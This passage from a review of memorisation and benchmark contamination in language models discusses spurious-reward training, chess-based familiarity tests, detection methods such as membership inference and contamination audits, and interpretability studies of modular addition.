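A different explanation, from Shao and colleagues, is that random rewards reinforce useful habits from pretraining. Before the extra training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and instead wrote out a predicted output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. (The paper also gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

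To test whether writing code caused the improvement, they made models begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training also gave some evidence that code mattered, because rewarding any boxed answer no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the reward also required an answer without Python. But rewarding particular wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score under that restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

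The accuracy figures also suggest that more frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If every answer had contained code and code answers had stayed 60.9% accurate, total accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the 21.4-point gain from coin tosses. The rest must come from better answers within each style. Shao and colleagues mention that training may also encourage less repetition.

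Their account and the contamination account overlap. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, but stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story. They infer that the model had seen many worked solutions that used code during pretraining. A model could therefore have memorised a type of solution from contaminated data and still have to calculate each answer.

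### Random rewards on new problems

Later work disputes both the role of clipping and the need for contamination. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of words. Scores often improved in their runs without clipping and got worse in some runs with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no comparable improvement in their main runs without clipping, though scores in additional runs rose or fell by chance. Because the results vary this much between runs, they are weak evidence for choosing one mechanism over another.

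Chen and colleagues also report gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. They conclude that contamination does not explain the gains, but this experiment cannot exclude it, because they also state that both the model's base and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500.

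They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of the G responses to a problem are correct, random rewards deprive the correct ones of an expected

n(G − n) / G

of the credit that accurate rewards would have given them. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and in every case it equals the full credit that accurate rewards would have given. The formula may help to explain why training is steadier when most answers are right. It does not explain why accuracy should rise.

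The best evidence that random rewards can work without contamination comes from generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from different points in the original training of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They trained each checkpoint on synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K, with either accurate or random rewards, and tested it on held-out ones.

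At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Accurate rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint, taken after the developers had begun training on more selective and task-focused data, solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. The model cannot have memorised the answers to these problems, but the task-focused data may well have included similar problems.

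The effect of random rewards varied widely across 12 versions from this later stage. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings of text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. Choosing the best run inflates the result, since identifying it requires the correct answers to the test problems, but a rise of 48 points is far too large for ordinary sampling error.

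A model cannot learn to solve word problems from random strings and coin tosses, so it must already have had most of the ability, and the training made it more likely to use that ability. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing words. The answer format could also contribute, because the instruction specifies how to write the final answer.

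The studies show that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data, and that random rewards sometimes raise scores on problems a model has never seen. It is unknown how much of Qwen2.5's gain came from recalled answers, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. A better experiment would keep the original training and reward, and test the model on both MATH-500 and new competition problems of matched difficulty. It would include several runs and the untrained model's score with its best prompt.

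Spurious rewards are a useful control, whatever the mechanism behind their effect. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference recommends that reinforcement learning studies include a run with them. If that run improves the score as much as a run with accurate rewards, the improvement is not evidence that the model learned anything from the correct answers.

### Grading chess positions by familiarity

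The completion test sorts whole benchmarks into seen and unseen, but a new problem can still closely resemble an old one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) instead uses three grades of familiarity. Chess suits this approach because its rules are fixed, a strong chess program can evaluate any move, and large databases show which positions people have played.

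Each of the three grades has 500 chess positions, sampled in a different way from the same problem space. Familiar positions are openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. Near-familiar positions come from ten random legal moves by each side. None is in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game. For unfamiliar positions, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which gives boards that would hardly ever arise in play.

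Each model received a text description of the position and had to recommend a move. The table shows the percentage of moves that broke the rules or that the program could not read.

| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Near-familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
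| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The GPT rows use moves given by start and end square, while the last two rows use standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little. Claude's 72% is also partly an artefact, because in 40% of the unfamiliar positions its response reached the 1,024-token limit, usually before it had given a move. Of the responses that finished, 54.3% gave an illegal move.

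Every model did worst on unfamiliar positions, and all except GPT-5 with moderate reasoning also did worse on near-familiar positions than on familiar ones. Dividing positions only into seen and unseen would have hidden the large difference in results between near-familiar and unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in near-familiar positions, so it did not need to have seen those positions to follow the rules.

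Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to satisfy when the king is under attack, or in check, because the player must deal with the threat and most moves that would normally be legal are not. The side to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 3.4% of the near-familiar and 0.4% of the familiar ones. In the unfamiliar positions, 21.9% of the moves by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning were illegal when the king was in check and only 0.9% when it was not, so almost all of its illegal moves there were made in check.

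Familiarity still seems to matter for the other models. In positions without check, GPT-4o made illegal moves 32.7% of the time when the position was near-familiar and 51.7% of the time when it was unfamiliar, and the rate rose for every model. The positions also differed in other ways, such as the number of pieces, so even this comparison does not isolate familiarity.

Move quality is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues used a chess program to measure how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 12 in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones. The losses of Leela Chess Zero, a specialised neural network that never made an illegal move, also varied, from about 4 in its best grade to 54 in its worst. Some of the language models' decline therefore probably reflects harder positions.

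More reasoning helped GPT-5 in every grade, but Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that it widened the relative gap. Loss in unfamiliar positions was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones with less reasoning, and about 25 times with more. The absolute gap shrank from roughly 800 to under 300. The ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions had become very small, so it only weakly supports their suggestion that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised.

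GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger. The design would work equally well on them because a tester can produce new positions of every grade at any time. Pleiss and colleagues suggest comparing rare positions that could arise in real games, matched by the number of pieces and legal moves. Also matching them by whether the king is in check would remove the largest known difference in difficulty.

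## Other ways to detect memorisation: copied text, likelihoods and stored bits

Testing on fresh samples measures how well a model does on new problems, but reveals little about what it has stored from its training samples. Other methods test for this stored information directly. Many come from research on privacy and copyright, where the main worry is that a model will repeat a private email or a page of a novel.

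### Searching the training data for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test problems. A program cuts each problem into short runs of, for example, 13 words and looks for the same runs in the training data. The search doesn't require access to the model, but it does require the training data, which developers seldom publish. When they do, the search can prove that the data contained copies of test problems, as it did for about half of ZebraLogic's test set in the data for Olmo 3.

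Searching for copied text usually misses reworded copies, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. It can also mistake new generated puzzles for copies, because they share fixed text. If every puzzle opens with the same 20-word sentence, any two puzzles have at least eight 13-word runs in common, and a simple search would report every fresh sample as a copy. Comparing the abstract form of each puzzle avoids both errors.

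Even a true match shows only that the model had an opportunity to memorise. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, for example, the many duplicates hardly affected the score.

### Repeating text word for word

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to continue a training text word for word when given its beginning. Wu and colleagues tested for it on MATH-500 with a completion test, which requires the text and the model's output but not the rest of the training data.

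In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tracked this kind of memorisation during fine-tuning. They trained eight open models, with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, on up to 5,000 examples at a time from collections of reviews, news summaries, medical questions and general instructions. After each of up to eight passes through the data, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and had it continue the text, always choosing its most likely next token. They counted the next 20 tokens of the example as memorised if the model reproduced them exactly.

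Verbatim memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes over the training data, often before performance on held-out data peaked, so the usual rule of stopping at that peak does not prevent it. The share of memorised passages also grew with model size. Without countermeasures, it averaged 12.2% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, 21.8% for one with 12 billion and 25.7% for the largest.

Partial copying gave an early warning of memorisation, because a model's output shared more runs of four to six tokens with passages it was about to memorise than with other passages. When Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training once this overlap reached a fixed level, the largest model's memorisation rate fell from 25.7% to 11.6%, but its task performance also fell by about eight points. Penalising overconfident predictions of such runs during training worked better, reducing the memorisation rate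 to 7.4% and task performance by about five points.

Models memorise much less text verbatim when they see a large dataset only once. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass over a million sequences. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50. The share memorised by a model with 1.4 billion parameters ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for company emails, excluding sequences the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. In a family of models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data, so doubling the size raised the rate by 31% to 78%.

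Borkar and colleagues predicted which sequences a model would memorise from measurements on the original model, such as how well it already predicted a sequence and how much one training step on that sequence would improve that prediction. For web text, the 1% of sequences their classifier ranked as most at risk included about 95% of those the 1.4-billion-parameter model later memorised. A tester who can alter only a few training puzzles could use such a ranking to choose them.

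A model can also produce the right words without having stored them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a suitable prompt can draw almost any text from a model, such as a request to repeat the word "cat" 1,000 times. A model can likewise complete a sum that it has never seen. Running the same test on unseen text shows how often a model succeeds without memorisation. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on little data, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With more data, the share of training passages they could complete fell until it matched the share for unseen passages. By then the models were completing training passages only because some ordinary text is easy to predict. The difference between the two shares is therefore a better sign of memorisation than the first share alone,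 just as the generalisation gap is the difference between two accuracies.

A model's failure to recite training text is weak evidence that it has stored nothing. Morris and colleagues trained some models that could not complete any of their training passages, yet other methods could identify those passages almost perfectly. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *WildTrace* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains a model to predict only the response, with the question as context. A model can then store an answer without learning to recite the question.

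### Measuring memorisation in bits

Morris and colleagues propose a definition of memorisation that separates it from generalisation. They measure how much information a model holds about a training sample, then subtract the part that could be predicted from the true data-generating process. They call the remainder *unintended memorisation*. Their example is a training sample that contains a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. To someone who knew no arithmetic, these 31 digits would look random and take about 103 bits to record. But the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, so it adds nothing to the model's unintended memorisation.

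The theory defines information as the length of the shortest description of a text, which nobody can compute in general. Morris and colleagues therefore estimate it from probabilities, using the fact that a good compression program needs about −log₂ p bits for a text to which it gives probability p. With the true process alone, the cost of a sample x is −log₂ p_process(x). With the model available too, the program can use whichever of the two gives the higher probability. The saving is

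unintended memorisation of x = max(0, log₂[p_model(x) / p_process(x)]).

If a model gives a training puzzle 1,000 times the probability that the generator does, it has stored about 10 bits about that puzzle. You can often calculate the generator's probability, p_process, exactly. The true process behind ordinary text is unknown, so Morris and colleagues substitute another model trained on more data, and their result depends on which model they choose.

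The definition also measures how much a model memorises about the planted errors described earlier. If a program flips 10% of yes-or-no answers at random, each flipped answer has a probability of 0.1 under the process that generates the data. A model that has become certain of a flipped answer has therefore stored log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, about it. Becoming certain of an unflipped answer takes only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because the rule already gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

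However, the method cannot distinguish a lookup table of correct answers from a reasoning procedure. If a model has stored the answer to 2¹⁰⁰, the true process predicts that answer with certainty, so the method counts no unintended memorisation for it. The same holds for a model that has stored the correct roles in 1,000 logic puzzles. Only information that the true process does not determine, such as which puzzles were in the training set, counts as unintended memorisation.

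To measure how much a network can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no rule to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the total stored by a model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 25 million bits, or 36,000 such strings. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Training may not find the best way to store the strings, so these figures are minimum estimates of capacity.

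On real text, unintended memorisation also rose as the training set grew, until the data exceeded the model's capacity. It then fell, and the model got better at predicting unseen text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by learning what different passages have in common.

This pressure is probably weak when a large model learns from a small fine-tuning set. An eight-person logic puzzle takes about 80 bits to specify if all 10²⁴ possible puzzles are equally likely, and its answer takes eight more. A thousand puzzles with their answers take about 88,000 bits. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter extends to a model with eight billion parameters, they would fill about 0.0003% of its capacity, so limited storage could not explain why such a model would learn to solve the puzzles instead of storing them.

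### Leaving an example out of training

Another method asks how a model would have done on an example if that example had not been in its training data. The difference is the example's *counterfactual memorisation*:

(accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (accuracy on x of models trained without x).

For the storing model on two-person puzzles, this is 75 percentage points for each training puzzle, the same as the model's generalisation gap. The two match because the generator drew each puzzle independently, so x is a fresh sample for a model trained without it. Averaged over many training sets, the first term is the training accuracy, and the second is the fresh-sample accuracy of models trained on one fewer example.

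Fresh samples thus give nearly the same average as the counterfactual method, with only one training run. The counterfactual method can also show which examples a model depends on, but it takes a lot of compute because the tester must be able to repeat the training many times. One relatively small design uses 40 models, each trained on a random half of the data, so that about 20 models see any given example and the rest don't. When each outcome is simply right or wrong, the difference in accuracy between the two groups on one example has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

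This method can miss memorisation when the training set contains duplicates. If a puzzle appears twice, removing one copy may change nothing, even though every model has stored the answer. The method can also mistake learning for memorisation when an example teaches something unique. If only one training puzzle contains the phrase "if and only if", models trained without it may fail on it because they never learned what the phrase means. Because every measurement comes from retrained models, the method describes a way of training rather than one finished model. Morris and colleagues regard it as a case of their own definition in which another model of the same family replaces the true process.

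### Guessing whether a model saw an example

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a finished model gives to the tokens of a text, and needs neither the training data nor repeated training. The simplest version calculates the text's loss, the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier, which measures how surprising the tokens are on average. Training on a text usually lowers its loss, so the tester guesses that the model was trained on every text whose loss is below some cutoff.

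*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes several refinements. One, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. A text that the model wasn't trained on tends to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and training on the text raises many of those probabilities. A later version, Min-K%++, compares each token's log-probability with the average and spread of the log-probabilities for all the tokens that could have appeared there. Another subtracts the loss under a second model, because a simple text has a low loss whether or not a model was trained on it.

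Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen example above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Zhang, Liu and Wei tested 13 detectors under realistic conditions. They trained the seven-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 on 2.15 million examples by SFT, then on 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, then on 170,000 prompts by reinforcement learning (RL). They set aside 250 random examples for each of four kinds of task before training, so the seen and unseen examples came from the same source. The best detector, Min-K%++, had an average AUROC of only 0.558. It reached 0.758 for question answering after SFT, but after RL no detector exceeded 0.546 on any task.

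The size of the training set explains much of this. When Zhang and colleagues used only 20,000 SFT examples, one detector had an AUROC of 0.927. With a million examples, including all the same test items, it fell to 0.517. Morris and colleagues found the same relationship in models trained from scratch, and predict that loss-based detection will fail for a typical example in a modern model's pretraining data. Detection is much easier when the fine-tuning set is small. At a million examples, comparison with a second model raised the average AUROC of a loss-based score from 0.62 to between 0.68 and 0.74.

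Membership inference gives false alarms when the two groups of examples differ in something other than whether the model trained on them. Zhang and colleagues compared question-answering examples with mathematics examples, none of which the model had trained on. The loss-based detector still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.949, which would have looked like excellent detection if one group had been labelled "seen". The unseen examples must therefore come from the same source as the suspected ones. A generator can produce any number of such examples, so fresh samples are useful as a control for membership inference as well as a separate test.

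### Auditing a whole benchmark

A detector that is unreliable for single examples may still show that a model has seen a benchmark as a whole. Order tests do this using the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If that order is random, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give it the highest probability than any other order. The tester calculates the model's probability for the questions in their published order and in many random shuffles. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order will have a higher probability than all of 199 shuffles only 1 time in 200.

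An order test needs the published file and the model's token probabilities, but no training data or unseen questions. It gives false alarms if the published order has a pattern, such as easy questions first. It can also miss contamination, because fine-tuning programs usually shuffle their examples, and training on a shuffled copy should not make the model assign a higher probability to the original order.

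A different approach adds up weak evidence from many questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how much contamination such an audit can find. Suppose a model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark's questions and the tester examines m of them. Whether any test can detect this depends on

α · ρ · √m,

where ρ, the separability, measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions. If P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of an outcome on a seen and an unseen question, ρ² is the average of (P₁/P₀ − 1)² over unseen questions. When the product is close to zero, no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises false alarms. If the model behaves identically on both kinds of question, ρ is zero and no number of questions will help.

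A particular detector may not use all the available evidence. Its efficacy e, which is never greater than ρ, is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. Contamination moves the average score over the benchmark by αe standard deviations, and the standard error of that average is 1/√m standard deviations. To keep false alarms at 5% and detect real contamination 80% of the time, the movement must be about 2.486 standard errors. The smallest detectable fraction is therefore approximately

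α_min = 2.486 / (e · √m).

Suppose a model answers 50% of unseen questions correctly and 75% of seen ones. A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers are right, so the efficacy is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For a benchmark of 500 questions,

α_min = 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.36) ≈ 0.22.

The audit would reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least about 111 of the 500 questions. If the model had seen only 50, the audit would detect this about 30% of the time. Finding 5% contamination with the same detector would take almost 10,000 questions.

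This calculation assumes that the tester knows the model's accuracy on unseen questions exactly. If the tester estimates it from 500 fresh samples, the sampling error in that estimate raises the smallest detectable fraction to about 31%. A finding of no evidence therefore means little without the efficacy and the number of questions.

Shihab and colleagues warn that the approximation fails for small audits. When a detector has high efficacy, the formula may give a sample size of only a few dozen questions. In nine experiments that passed their checks, audits of the size given by the formula should have detected contamination 80% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 1% to 74%. A likely reason is that averages over so few questions do not follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes, though the researchers did not isolate the cause. Choosing the audit size by simulating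 the actual test on known seen and unseen examples worked better. It gave detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of the nine experiments, but produced no recommended size in the ninth.

How well a loss-based audit detects contamination also depends on the form of the leaked text. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 reading-comprehension questions, showing it each one four times in some form. Exact copies lowered the loss on the original questions the most, compared with a model that had not seen them. Paraphrases lowered it about 70% as much, and copies with the words in a different order 44% as much. Training on only the answers and their explanations had no measurable effect on this loss. A loss-based audit could therefore miss a leak of the answers, which might matter more than a leak of the questions.

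### Reinforcement learning leaves little trace in the loss

The training method affects detection as much as the form of the leaked text does. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the same mathematics problems. They put 64 problems from MATH-500 into the training data of Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. The RLVR training used 640 problems in all. The table gives the AUROC for telling the 64 training problems from the held-out ones. Exposure to the 64 training problems is equal in the last two rows.

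| Training | Using the loss | Using the least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| RLVR | 0.494 | 0.500 |

After two passes of SFT, the loss identified most of the training problems, but after RLVR it was no better than guessing. Yet accuracy on the training problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on unseen problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%, widening the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points.

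The loss did not distinguish seen from unseen problems after RLVR because RLVR did not train the model to predict the reference solutions. SFT does, and the detectors measure how well the model predicts those same words. RLVR instead rewarded the model for a correct final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in the required format. The loss on the reference solutions rose during RLVR, but by almost exactly the same amount for seen and unseen problems.

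The accuracy gap is weaker evidence than the difference in AUROC. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, and more than half of the widening came from worse results on unseen problems. Training on some problems could have interfered with others, rather than causing the model to store answers. Still, the experiment shows that a normal loss on seen problems is no evidence against contamination during RLVR. Comparing accuracy on seen and fresh problems can detect an effect that does not appear in the loss.

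### Detectors designed for reinforcement learning

Some newer detectors look for other traces of RL. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, which is based on the observation that RL tends to narrow a model's solutions to a problem. The model is asked to solve a problem, then shown its own solution and asked for a different one. The second solution should resemble the first more closely if the model was trained on the problem.

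Self-Critique compares how certain the model was at each step rather than the words it chose. The measure is the entropy of the next token,

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. It is zero when the model is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely. Each solution gives a sequence of entropies, E₁ or E₂, and the score is

cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (length of the shorter / length of the longer).

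If one solution has 300 tokens and the other 400, the last factor is 0.75. The method needs only the model's output and the probabilities of its few most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial services provide.

Tao and colleagues tested it on two seven-billion-parameter models, using two mathematics competitions and two kinds of generated logic problem. The average AUROC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other, while methods based only on likelihood performed close to chance. For Knights and Knaves puzzles, they used the published training puzzles as the seen group and newly generated ones as the unseen group. The AUROCs for the two models were 0.66 and 0.63. This was their fairest test in one respect, because the unseen puzzles could not have been in the models' earlier training data.

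These results have not carried over to large-scale training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.500, and it was no better than guessing on the model trained with RL. One difficulty is that RL can make a model's solutions less varied on new problems as well as on those seen in training. A model that has mastered a type of puzzle might solve every example in the same way, and the detector could wrongly flag this consistency as memorisation.

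*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internal activity. The method replaces a key piece of information in a problem with a blank, then compares how much the activity changes with how much it changes when similar problems are edited in the same way. It also measures the direction of the change and how stable the activity is when the wording varies. This requires full access to the model and some problems it is known not to have seen. The AUROC was 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 for three models trained with RL.

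Each of these figures comes from 30 seen and 30 unseen problems. With that few problems, the score of a detector that guesses has a standard error of about 0.075, so 0.54 is no evidence of detection and 0.63 is weak evidence. The score of 0.80 is too high to be chance, but the seen problems came from the models' training sets and the unseen ones from a 2026 competition. Gwak and colleagues may therefore have detected a difference between the two sources rather than memorisation, as in the comparison of question answering with mathematics.

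The Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), from Yin and colleagues, uses RL to detect training data. The tester takes a copy of the model, gives it the beginnings of suspected texts, and rewards continuations that resemble the true ones. If the original model trained on a text, the copy should learn to reconstruct it more easily. To avoid teaching the copy the texts, the tester also rewards resemblance to continuations of other texts. Yin and colleagues did not design ADRA to find data from a model's own RL training, and they did not test it for that purpose.

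A version of ADRA that also uses likelihoods reached an AUROC of 0.859 for competition problems in an SFT dataset, compared with 0.783 for Min-K%++. The seen problems were from 2021 to 2024 and the unseen ones from 2025, so differences between years may have contributed to these results. The method needs the model's weights and enough computing power to train the model further. Dai and colleagues do not rule out that detectors could find RLVR data without using likelihoods, but none of the evidence so far shows one doing this reliably at a realistic scale.

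### Comparison with fresh samples

One of these methods can disagree with a fresh-sample test without either being wrong. For the addition model trained by Du and colleagues, testing on the training samples would correctly show that the model had stored many false answers, and testing on fresh samples would correctly show that it had generalised. The table gives a comparable case for each method, some of them hypothetical.

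| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | A case where it disagrees with fresh samples and both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Does the model solve new problems from the same process? | The generator and the model's answers | |
| Text overlap | Are the test problems in the training data? | The training data | The search finds copies of a benchmark, but the model does equally well on new problems of the same kind. |
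| Verbatim reproduction | Can the model recite a training text? | The text and the model's output | The model recites more training text after each pass, while its performance on new examples is still improving. |
| Stored bits | What does the model know about a sample beyond what the process predicts? | Token probabilities from the model, and the process or a substitute for it | A lookup table of correct answers has no unintended memorisation in its answers, but fails on new problems. |
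| Counterfactual memorisation | How much does success on an example depend on training on it? | The training data and the means to retrain many times | One mislabelled puzzle has a large effect on the answer to that puzzle and none on accuracy elsewhere. |
| Membership inference | Did the model train on this example? | Token probabilities and comparable unseen examples | After RLVR the loss shows no difference between seen and unseen problems, but accuracy does. |
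| Order test | Does the model prefer a benchmark's published order? | Token probabilities and the published file | A model that trained on a shuffled copy shows no preference, but scores much lower on new problems than on the benchmark. |
| Self-Critique | Does the model keep to one line of solution? | Output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens | The model repeats its solution to a training problem when asked for another, and also solves new problems. |
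| LaRA | Does the network's activity respond unusually to changes in a problem? | Internal activity and known unseen problems | The activity is unusual for the training problems, but the model solves new ones equally well. |
| ADRA | Can further training bring out a text that the model has seen? | The model's weights and the means to train them | The copy reconstructs old worked solutions, while the original model solves new problems by a general method. |

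## Looking inside the network for the procedure

Two networks with the same accuracy on fresh samples can compute their answers differently, and the difference may matter when the sampler or the rule changes. Some researchers therefore study a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity on particular problems. Their most complete results are for modular addition, the task that Liu and Lu gave their networks.

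### Grokking

Networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training samples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible problems. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out problems hardly rose before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up.

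A tester who scored this network at step 10,000 would have correctly concluded that it had only memorised, but with more of the same training it generalised. Delays like this were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. On some formulas, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even when 95% of the problems were in the training set.

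### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

The method resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. So 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using the identities

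cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y.

For 300° and 150°, the cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0 and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from 90°. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

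The network modulo 113 uses five such circles at once. On circle k, adding 1 turns the angle by k/113 of a full turn, and the five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The score of a possible answer c is a weighted sum over the circles of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. When k is 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five circles had equal weight, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total and the right one would score 5.

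Regular waves in the weights and activity first suggested this method, and Nanda and colleagues confirmed it by editing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons, the individual units in a layer, with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, accuracy did not change. When they instead removed the parts of the activity that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing.

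*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeated this kind of test on networks that learned modular arithmetic in several artificial languages. It reports that a small set of waves was again sufficient and necessary for good performance.

### Different methods for the same sums

Some networks learn modular addition without using rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the text, and used the rotation method. The other had a simplified, constant form of attention and averaged the positions of the two numbers.

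On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that direction gives the answer, 4. Unlike rotation, this method has a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have the same midpoint, the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. A formula that includes this weakness explained 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with 75% for the rotation formula. When Zhong and colleagues restricted that network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The rotating network got 100% with three circles.

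*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks nevertheless share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

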